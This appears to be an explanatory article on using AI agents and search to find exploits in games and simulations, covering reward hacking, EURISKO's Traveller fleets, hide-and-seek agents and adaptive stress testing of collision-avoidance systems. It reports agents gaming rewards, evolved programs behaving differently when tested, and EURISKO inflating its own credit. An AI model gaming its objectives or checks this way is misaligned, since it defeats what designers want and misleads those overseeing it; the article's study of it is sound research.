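# Using AI agents to find exploits and unintended strategies in games and simulations

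## What counts as an exploit in a game or simulation?

An exploit is a way of playing a game that gains an advantage from something the game's designers did not intend. Examples include walking through a wall that should be solid and repeatedly buying an item in one shop to sell at a profit in another. Simulations, which are programs that imitate some part of the world, such as an aircraft landing or a battle, also have exploits. For example, a plan can succeed in a simulation because of an error in its physics.

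Players and professional testers find exploits by hand. Since the 1990s, researchers have also found them with software that plays the game, at first by accident and later on purpose. Game studios have reason to want such software, since hundreds of people may work on one modern game and its maps can cover square kilometers. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the game publisher Electronic Arts, argues that testing such a game with people alone is impractical and expensive.

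### Agents, rewards and search

An agent is a program that observes a game or simulation and chooses actions in it. In tic-tac-toe, for example, an agent playing X observes the marks on the board and picks an empty square. Its policy is the rule that gives a move, or a probability for each possible move, for every position it could face. An episode is one game, from the empty board to a win or a draw. The reward is the number that training or search tries to maximize. Here it could be 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss.

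Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. In a simple version, the agent keeps a table with one number for each position: its current estimate of the probability of winning from there. A position with three Xs in a row gets 1, a lost or drawn position gets 0, and every other position starts at 0.5. The agent usually moves to the position with the highest number. Now and then it moves at random instead, because otherwise it would never discover that a move with a low estimate is in fact good. After each ordinary move it shifts the earlier position's number toward the later one's:

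V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ is the later one, V is the number in the table, and α is a small fraction that sets the size of the step. With α = 0.1, a position valued at 0.5 that leads straight to a win rises to 0.55. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads back to the opening moves. Most video games have too many positions for a table, so programmers use a neural network instead, which can also estimate values for positions the agent has never seen.

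A tree search program looks ahead by listing every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of the game. It then works backward, assuming each side picks its best move. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, few enough for a computer to check them all. In a larger game, the program examines only part of the tree and may judge a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it.

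Evolutionary search borrows from biology. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes its ingredients as copying, variation and selection. To learn tic-tac-toe, a program would start with random policies, have each play a few hundred games, and score them with a fitness function, such as the share of games won. It would then copy the best ones with small random changes and repeat. The search uses only the final scores, not information about which move won a game.

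All these methods need an opponent. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so in tic-tac-toe it learns to play both X and O. The textbook section *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the agent trains against someone else, that opponent can play badly until the agent settles on a poor strategy, then switch to a strategy that beats it.

### Five things people call exploits

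Bergdahl and colleagues define a game exploit as "a class of bugs" that gives a player an unfair advantage. They contrast it with logical bugs, such as a spot on the map where players get stuck, which have unintended effects but need not help anybody. To test for exploits, they built a small map in which one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. A scripted agent that followed the map's ready-made walking routes went around the wall, but a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for getting closer to its goal learned to go through it. The researchers consider such an agent useful for testing because it has no prior understanding of how people are supposed to play.

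That definition fits the missing wall well but is too narrow in general, because players can gain an unwanted advantage from a program that has no bugs. It helps to ask who would have to change what to prevent the advantage.

A bug is a case where the program does not follow its own rules, such as a wall that a player can walk through. Programmers fix it in the code or the map data.

A loophole exists when the program works correctly but its rules allow an outcome the designers did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a simulated game of hide-and-seek whose playground at first had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, grabbed a movable wall and ran backward behind it forever, so the seekers never saw them. Because the code had not failed, the researchers had to change the rules by enclosing the playground and adding a penalty for leaving it.

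An overpowered option is a weapon, unit or starting position so strong that choosing it affects the result more than playing well does. Designers usually fix it by changing a number, such as a price, a speed or an amount of damage. DARPA, the US military's research agency, calls a game balanced if players of equal skill each win about half the time, and unbalanced if one of them wins more because of how the game is built. Tic-tac-toe between beginners who pick squares at random is unbalanced in this sense, because X, who moves first, wins about 58 percent of games and O about 29 percent. DARPA observes that game companies seek balance because balanced games are more entertaining, while military strategists look for technologies that maximize imbalance.

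Sometimes the flaw is in a particular opponent rather than in the game. A player who never blocks diagonals will keep losing at tic-tac-toe to anyone who notices, and the remedy is to improve that player. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. They trained an attacking player against the computer-controlled goalie and collected the ways the attacker scored. If the studio dislikes one of them, its developers rework the goalie without changing the rules of hockey. A tree search that assumes perfect replies can miss these weaknesses because it avoids any position where a perfect opponent would win, even if the actual opponent always blunders there.

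In the last case, the strategy is surprising but fair, so it is not an exploit and the game needs no repair. In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, which became famous as Move 37. Go players learn to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth line, and some suspected that the operator had placed the stone by mistake. The poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars in situations where people rarely bet more than 150. Strong players had avoided such overbets because they associated them with bad play, but many have since adopted them. Both programs gained their advantage from rules that worked as everyone understood them.

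An agent cannot separate exploits from legitimate strategies, because winning through a broken wall may earn the same reward as winning with a brilliant move. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with Move 37 near the desirable end, and write that they have no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones. Fuchs and colleagues likewise let playtesters decide which of the goals their agents score are unwanted.

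People can also disagree about how to classify a strategy. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board. One program, produced by evolutionary search, won many games by choosing an extremely distant square. According to Lehman and colleagues, the opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. A programmer would call that a bug in the losing programs. A tournament organizer might see a loophole and limit how far away a player may move. Whoever entered the winning program could fairly reply that handling a large board was part of the contest.

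### Hard cases

Designers sometimes adopt an effect they never planned. In the 1991 fighting game *Street Fighter II*, a player can cancel one move by starting another and so link several hits into a combo. For years, fans were unsure whether this was deliberate. The lead designer, Akira Nishitani, eventually explained that the team had noticed the effect, found it interesting, saw that it caused no bugs and decided to make it a feature (Rose, 2013). If they had decided against it, players who canceled moves would have been exploiting a flaw in the same code. Whether a strategy is an exploit therefore depends on what the designers want, which can't be determined from the code alone. A strategy can stop being an exploit without any change to the program.

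"The designers" may also be several hundred people. Suppose one of them sets how high a character can jump, another places a crate beside a building, and a third plans the story on the assumption that nobody reaches the roof before the final chapter. The jump and the crate both work as intended, but a player who uses them to reach the roof early spoils the story. Asking what each contributor intended won't settle whether this is an exploit, so it is more workable to go by the judgment of whoever has the authority to change the game.

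The *NHL* development team advised Fuchs and colleagues on how far apart two shots must be to count as different strategies. Playtesters can also give the system a list of scoring methods that the studio wants to keep, so that the search ignores them. Even so, the researchers warn that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. For example, their software initially recorded a strategy only when a shot occurred, so it missed goals that their agents scored without shooting until the researchers corrected it. Designers often decide that a strategy is unintended only after someone shows it to them.

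A simulation can follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong about its subject. Tic-tac-toe doesn't have this problem because it doesn't represent anything. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, and an evolutionary search looked for the arrangement with the least energy. It put all the atoms at the same point in space. The program had calculated the energy as the model prescribed, but the model did not rule out this physically impossible arrangement. The physicists patched the model, the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

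Another search in the same collection produced a lens system twice as good as earlier designs, but one lens was more than 20 meters thick. This is closer to an ordinary loophole, because the designers had forgotten to limit the thickness and one more line in the specification would exclude the result. The carbon model, by contrast, was wrong about nature, and people needed some knowledge of physics to notice the error.

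Krakovna and colleagues use the term "failure of abstraction" for the general problem, in which the person who sets the task makes a wrong assumption about the domain, often without noticing, and the agent's solution depends on it. The fault then lies in the simulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what it represents for a stated purpose, and only a comparison with the subject itself will reveal it. Dharna and colleagues describe a case where that comparison was easy. Two researchers trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game *Doom*, and the agent found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing. The researchers could test the trick in *Doom* itself, where it does not work. A simulation of a future war can't be checked this way because the war has not happened.

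### Exploit-finding and specification gaming

AI researchers call many of these behaviors specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

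The same thing can happen in tic-tac-toe. Suppose a programmer rewards the agent for each X it places, thinking that more marks mean more chances to win. The agent will pass up a win on its third mark because it can place up to five in a longer game. The flaw is in the reward, so the programmer has to fix that rather than the game or the opponent.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this a formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, the one the agent receives, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The proxy is unhackable if, for any two policies π and π′ under consideration,

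J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π).

A proxy passes the test if a gain on it never comes with a loss on the true reward. Counting Xs fails because a policy that drags games out can place more Xs but win less often.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments. In a flawed environment, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or an omission lets the agent skip the challenge. These cases are exploits in the sense used for games. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two categories fuzzy. In the endless hide-and-seek chase, for example, the designers changed both the playground and the reward.

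Exploit-finding differs from specification gaming in what the people running the agent wanted. If they wanted a robot that stacks blocks or a program that wins races, a trick that satisfies the reward without completing the task exposes a flaw in the objective they wrote. A tester who wants to know where a game breaks wants the agent to find such tricks. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming "a good sign" in algorithm research because the agent has found a new way to reach the objective it was given.

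In 1997 the computer scientist Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design control software for the cable that stops an aircraft on a carrier deck. Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved software applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and awarded a perfect score. The experiment failed by the first standard, because the software would have been disastrous on a real carrier, but it succeeded by the second, because it exposed a serious fault in the simulator. Feldt later developed ideas about using evolutionary search to test software.

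## What have agents found when they were told only to win?

A computer program called EURISKO won a national wargame tournament with a fleet that exploited the game's rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote the program to make discoveries in many fields by using and inventing heuristics, or rules of thumb. In 1981 and 1982 he entered its designs in the US championship of Trillion Credit Squadron, a game of fleet battles set in the science fiction world of *Traveller*. Nobody on the project had played the game before the first tournament.

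### EURISKO and the *Traveller* fleets

Each player had a budget of one trillion credits to design and build up to 100 ships. More than a hundred pages of rules set out the costs and tradeoffs. Thicker armor, for example, protected a ship but made it heavier, more expensive and less agile. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat counts about 50 choices per ship with roughly ten options for each, which gives something like 10^50 possible ship designs. The battles were tactically simple, so the better design usually won.

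Lenat typed in descriptions of 146 concepts, such as weapons and types of damage, and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO then worked in a cycle:

1. It changed a fleet, for instance by altering the number of ships or their weapons, and discarded any design that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favored the winner.
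4. It checked those rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.
5. It used the successful rules to guide its next changes.

The changes were random at first, but patterns soon appeared. Smaller ships, for example, did better. EURISKO also rated the worth of each concept, and its rating for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as simulations showed that a ship could afford enough armor to stop them. In total, it simulated about 10,000 battles, according to Johnson (1984) in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*.

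The resulting fleet had 96 ships. Of these, 75 were of one type, which was slow, heavily armored and covered in small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with huge guns and light armor. In a battle Lenat describes as typical, EURISKO had 81 ships left after the first exchange of fire and its opponent had 15. After the second the count was 70 to 11, and after the fourth it was 46 to 1. Most opponents resigned within a round or two.

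Some of EURISKO's advantage came from odd details in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed and extremely agile ship. In one simulated battle, a lifeboat had been the only survivor on its side, and nothing could hit it, round after round. In the tournament final, Lenat told his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave the tiny ship in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs and in effect restart the battle, repeatedly if necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

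The organizers then banned repairs. In a companion paper, Lenat describes two more EURISKO tactics that led to rule changes. One was to give a fighter just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier, then discard that equipment. The other was to use warships as the ships that had to stay behind the lines with reserve fuel, and swap them with damaged ships at the front. Lenat thought the new rules introduced more loopholes than they closed.

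For 1982 EURISKO produced nearly the opposite fleet, mostly very fast ships with no armor. One of the new loopholes was that the rules let a ship fire on itself. A damaged ship lowered the agility of the whole fleet, so EURISKO included a ship that sank itself when it was damaged. Lenat won again. The self-sinking ship became the famous part of the story, but Lenat credits the win in the final to a different ship, one with massive weapons and no defense, whose presence led the last opponent to resign. He told Johnson that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped competing.

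About every 12 hours, Lenat read through EURISKO's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won without the other. A participant in the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* goes further and suggests that Lenat won and EURISKO merely saved him tedious calculation. That seems too strong if Lenat is right that the program came up with all the innovative designs, but the 60/40 split is his own estimate.

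### A boat race and *Q\*bert*

In later cases the agent played the game itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed a high score would mean a well-run race.

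The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timed so that it came back just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the result to reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward along the way to make a task easier to learn. Here the extra reward changed which policy was best. The researchers suggested changing how the agent learns what to do, rather than moving the targets. For example, it could imitate human players, or people could rate its races.

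In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter tested a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s on eight Atari games. A neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers chose the joystick moves. In each round, the program tried 798 variants of the network and combined the 50 highest scorers into the network for the next round. The only objective was the score.

The search produced two strange strategies in *Q\*bert*, a game in which the player hops between platforms while being chased by enemies. In one, the agent stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick.

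In the other, the agent completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million points before time ran out. The researchers did not know why. The trick was also unreliable, as the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. A recording of a successful game would show a programmer where to look for the fault, but not which line of code to correct.

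### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams, hiders and seekers, by self-play in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders got a reward of 1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them, and −1 otherwise. Seekers got the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team got a reward for touching an object.

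At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. After only 10 million more, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building.

The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter, which the team called box surfing. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were standing on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box as well. The researchers left this in the game, and the hiders countered it by locking every box before they built their shelter.

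Other faults had no such counter. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several from OpenAI's announcement. Hiders forced ramps out of the arena by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The researchers set the penalty for straying too far at −10 to stop the endless running described earlier.

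Penalties did not always prevent unintended strategies. In one variant of hide-and-seek, seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost points when seekers collected it. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the still-immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had set a small penalty for hiders who came near the walls after the preparation phase. When the researchers extended this penalty to the whole game, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers from a distance.

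### Evolved creatures and programs

Lehman and colleagues report that in 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed. He wanted them to walk or crawl, but some evolved tall, rigid bodies and gained speed by falling over. The remedy was to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

A second case took longer to fix. Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment supplied different inputs from the normal one, and the surviving programs did not copy themselves when they received the test inputs. After Ofria made the inputs match, programs evolved that used their speed-ups only some of the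 time, at random, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking each family of programs in the normal environment and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

### Which kinds of exploit were these?

The cases cover all the categories from the previous section, including strategies that are surprising but fair.

| Kind | Examples | What would remove the advantage |
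|---|---|---|
| Bug | The blinking platforms in *Q\*bert*; ramps forced out of the arena | Corrected code |
| Loophole | The circling boat; the repeated jump in *Q\*bert*; the crew of 101; the self-sinking ship; the falling creatures | A new rule or a different way of scoring |
| Overpowered option | Cheap, heavily armored missile ships in 1981 | A change in prices or weapon strength |
| Weakness in an opponent | The tiny ship that other fleets could not hit | An opponent with the right weapon |
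| Surprising but fair | Hiders locking the ramps away | Nothing needs to change |

The tiny ship could go in two rows of the table. The rulebook contained a weapon that could hit it, an easily aimed accelerator that most players ignored because it did nothing to large armored ships. EURISKO's fleet carried a few of these in case an opponent also used a tiny ship. A better-prepared opponent could have countered the ship under the existing rules. The organizers still treated it as a loophole and banned the repairs that made it so useful.

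Box surfing is harder to classify. It was not strictly a bug, because the program ran as written. It arguably improved the game, since it gave the hiders something new to defend against. But the simulation misrepresented how bodies push boxes, and someone who wanted to transfer the strategy to a robot would call that a failure of fidelity.

### What the cases have in common

All these searches made many more attempts than a person could. Baker and colleagues ran 132 million games in 34 hours, more than a thousand per second, to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. In that many games, even a very unlikely sequence of moves will turn up, and training can then make it routine. EURISKO had far fewer trials, but its most useful ship still began as an accident.

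The agents also lacked a player's idea of what the game was about. Lenat thought this was why EURISKO did well. He later told Malcolm Gladwell (2009) that the other entrants were "filling in the holes in the rules with real-world, realistic answers." Even the publishers' own computer model of the game recommended about 20 huge ships. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because EURISKO started with concepts that Lenat had chosen. The fleet that took second place in 1981 was also similar to EURISKO's, though less extreme, so at least one other entrant had moved away from the standard design.

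Finally, each agent or program pursued a score that only stood in for what somebody wanted. In the boat race, the agent was rewarded for points rather than for racing. In the *Traveller* tournaments, the program helped Lenat win, as he wanted, but not in the kind of contest the organizers had in mind. The same thing happened inside EURISKO. According to Johnson, Lenat once noticed that the worth of a new heuristic kept rising, as though it had made a valuable discovery. It had been finding the concepts with the highest worth and entering its own name as their creator.

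### What a collection of anecdotes cannot show

These stories show that automated search can find exploits nobody expected, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital-evolution mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a collection of "greatest hits." People with nothing surprising to report had no reason to answer. A game studio therefore can't use the collection to estimate how likely a search is to find something, or how many faults it will miss.

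Stories also change as people retell them. In 1983 Lenat described the winning ships as slow and heavily armored, and said he had steered the program every day. In Gladwell's version, the ships had "absolutely no defense and no mobility," and Lenat gave the program no strategic direction. Gladwell also has EURISKO running on a hundred computers for ten hours a night for about a month, or roughly 30,000 hours of computing. Lenat reported 1,300 in his paper. Lenat's account deserves more trust because he wrote it himself within two years of the first tournament.

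Papers that report failed runs are more informative. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three agents on *Q\*bert* with their method, and only one averaged more than 17,000 points. In most runs of the submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent learned to dive to the bottom and fire left and right until the oxygen ran out. These agents had the same objective and about as much computing time as the one that found the scoring bug, but they got stuck in mediocre play.

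The strategies agents find also depend on how they are trained. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls from the hide-and-seek arena, they saw at most four of the six strategies, and only two in the simplest versions. They also varied the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the policy. With the two smallest batches, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps away, and box surfing did not appear.

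## Why reward an agent for breaking a game instead of winning it?

An agent that earns its reward by winning usually settles on one strong way to play. Fuchs and colleagues trained their hockey attacker 20 times from different random starts, rewarding it for every goal. Nine learned to score with a snap shot from the left side of the goal, and eleven with a backhand from the right. From these results, a playtester learns of two possible faults in the goalie. The studio would probably have to repair both and train again to find a third.

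Testers want a list of every serious exploit, including those that succeed less often than the best one. People who study balance want to know which changes to the game would give one side an advantage. A search for the strongest player provides neither, since it looks for a single policy and doesn't change the rules. DARPA started its Gamebreaker program partly because little AI research had dealt with changing a game instead of mastering it.

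### Five objectives

| Objective | What the search maximizes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | The share of games won | Faults that are not part of the strongest way to play |
| Visiting new states | The sum of 1/√N(s) over the states visited | Whether anything is wrong in those states |
| Playing unlike earlier strategies | (1/k) · [dist(b, b₁) + … + dist(b, bₖ)] | Whether the new strategy gains anything |
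| Reaching a failure | The sum of log p(x) over the steps of a run that ends in failure | Faults that nobody has defined as failures |
| Shifting the balance | abs(w − 0.5) − 0.05·D | Faults that help both sides equally |

The agent earns 1/√N(s) for reaching a state s, where N(s) counts its visits to that state, so a first visit earns 1, a fourth 1/2 and a hundredth 1/10. Curiosity rewards like this encourage an agent to explore widely, so it may find bugs such as a floor it can fall through. But they also make it somewhat worse at playing the game, as Fuchs and colleagues point out, so it can miss a weakness that takes good play to reach.

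The idea of rewarding strategies that differ from one another comes from evolutionary search, where it is called novelty search. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that a score can steer a search away from its goal. For example, a program that scores higher the closer it gets to a maze's exit can get stuck behind a wall near the exit when the way out begins in the opposite direction. They proposed dropping the score and rewarding only new behavior.

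To use novelty search, a researcher chooses a few numbers, b, that describe what a strategy does, such as the spot a player shoots from. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) gives the formula for a strategy's novelty score, which is the average distance from b to the k most similar strategies found so far. With k = 2, a shot taken 3 and 5 meters from the two nearest earlier shots scores 4.

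An agent rewarded only for novelty can keep finding new ways to play badly, because a game offers endless ways to do so. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost when nothing restricts the domain, and combines it with an ordinary objective and a person's choices. Fuchs and colleagues rewarded goals only if they did not resemble earlier ones, which produced varied strategies that still scored.

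"Reaching a failure" can mean several things. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability that some failure will occur. The answers can differ widely. For example, a system with 100,000 separate ways to fail, each with a probability of one in a million, fails one time in ten, even though its most likely failure looks negligible.

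### Rewarding a shift in the balance

The last objective in the table scores a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to a game's rules, units or numbers. Suppose two equally skilled players fight with different weapons and each wins half the time. Let w be the first player's win rate and D the number of points added to the damage that player's weapon does. The objective is

|w − 0.5| − 0.05·D.

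The absolute value counts a shift the same whichever side gains from it. Leaving the game unchanged scores 0. Raising the damage by 2 moves w to 0.71 and scores 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11. Raising it by 20 moves w to 0.99 and scores 0.49 − 1.00 = −0.51. The search therefore chooses the smaller change, though it would choose the larger one without the penalty.

The smaller change is also more informative. Designers already know that 20 extra points of damage win fights. But if 2 extra points are enough to swing 21 games in every 100, the game is sensitive to damage around that value, and a designer can look for the reason. Perhaps each player has 30 points of health, so raising the weapon's damage from 8 points to 10 reduces the number of hits needed to kill from four to three.

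The weight of 0.05 reflects a judgment about how large a change is worth reporting. It requires each extra point of damage to move the win rate by at least 5 percentage points. Since the win rate can move at most 50 points from even, no damage increase above 10 can score higher than leaving the game unchanged. With a weight of 0.01, the two changes would score 0.19 and 0.29, and the search would return the crude one. The order flips at a weight of about 0.016. A search that can also change prices and speeds needs a weight for each, and it isn't obvious how many points of speed should count as much as a point of damage.

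In this kind of search, one program proposes a change, and other agents then play the changed game many times to estimate w. If those agents haven't learned to use the stronger weapon, the estimate will be too low and the search will miss an important change. The objective also can't detect a trick that every player can use. If both players can duplicate money, the game may be ruined while w stays at 0.5.

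The same formula can serve other purposes with small adjustments. A studio repairing an unbalanced game would look for the change that brings w closest to 0.5 at the lowest cost. A planner who cares about only one side would drop the absolute value bars, so that a change that helps the opponent counts as a loss.

### Adaptive stress testing

Aviation researchers have worked out how to reward failure in the most detail. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, which track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb or descend when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), test flights during development cover only a small number of encounters, all arranged to keep the aircraft safely apart. Engineers therefore have to look for dangerous encounters in simulation, where random trials seldom produce one.

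Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others introduced adaptive stress testing for this purpose in 2015. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the full method and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. The agent controls the disturbances, meaning everything uncertain in the system's surroundings, but not ACAS X itself. It tries to cause a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

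In these experiments, the disturbances were the pilots' own maneuvers. A statistical model built from radar records of US air traffic gave the probability of each turn, climb or change of speed. Once ACAS X issued an instruction, the simulated pilot obeyed it after five seconds, or after three if the instruction revised an earlier one.

At each step, the agent chooses a disturbance x while the simulation is in state s, and receives a reward R:

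- R = R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure.
- R = −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, here the distance between the aircraft at their closest.
- R = log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in that state.

The agent uses the miss distance to tell which of two harmless runs came closer to disaster, so it can improve before it has ever caused a failure. The gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough that even a very improbable failure scores higher than a run without one. Once the agent has found a failure, it can raise its reward only by increasing the log-probabilities, so it looks for a likelier way to cause the same kind of event. A narrow miss that counts as a failure earns the same R_E as a head-on crash.

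The reward uses logarithms because a learning agent adds up its rewards, while the probability of a sequence of independent events is the product of their probabilities. For example, if one run has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and another has three steps with probability 0.5 each, the products are 0.00081 and 0.125, so the second run is about 150 times more likely. But the plain probabilities add up to 1.801 and 1.5, so an agent rewarded with those would choose the first run. The natural logarithms add up to −7.1 and −2.1, which gives the more likely run the higher total.

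Probability matters because some failure is nearly always possible. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. This limit applies to each individual failure, not to the chance that at least one will happen. It also assumes that the search found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck on a less likely one.

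The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see, so they let the agent choose the seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer generates "random" events. Because the same seeds always produce the same flight, a tree search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there, and the developers could replay any failure it found.

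#### What it found in ACAS X

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 rounds of search for each, and found near-collisions in 18. They also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Random simulation with the same computing time as the tree search found none in a set of 100 two-aircraft encounters. These figures are not accident rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the agent tried to cause it. Where the search found nothing, it may have missed a failure or there may have been none to find.

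In one two-aircraft case, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second response delay. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its instruction, the pilot again took time to respond, and the two aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter.

The most useful result came from encounters between three aircraft. The onboard systems coordinate in pairs which aircraft will climb and which will descend. Usually, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they pass above and below it. The search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages, so none got out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. This is a good sign for the method, because the search found a real design fault without any hint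 of where to look.

Lee and colleagues also ran a differential version, which looks for encounters where one system fails and another does not. It simulates both together, rewarding the agent for a failure in one and penalizing it for a failure in the other. Out of 27,000 flight paths, 28 ended in a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. With the roles reversed, the number was 39. A game studio could compare two versions of a game in the same way to see whether an update had introduced a fault.

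#### Later uses

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, looked for inconsistencies in the paths that an aircraft's navigation computer predicts. Their search found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and those failures were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which was faster and found failures that were more likely to occur. NASA has since released its own software for adaptive stress testing.

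In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues applied it to ships. Their agent steered two simulated ships and tried to make a third, equipped with a collision-avoidance system, hit one of them. They used a bell curve that made small course changes likely and abrupt ones unlikely, instead of a statistical model of real traffic. The agent also earned a reward for steering toward a point where it could intercept the third ship.

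The agent caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on, and the average over five separate training runs was 66.8. These results are less impressive because the tested system was simple. It reacted to only one ship at a time, always by slowing down and turning to starboard, and the researchers knew of this weakness before they began.

In a further test, the researchers made the system turn to port instead and ran the same agent again. Collisions fell from 68 to 19 because the agent had learned to beat a ship that turned to starboard. The new system still reacted to one ship at a time, and after more training against both versions, the agent caused collisions in 55 of the 100 situations with either one. Someone who saw only the earlier drop could therefore have wrongly concluded that the new system was much safer.

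### The problem of trivial breaks

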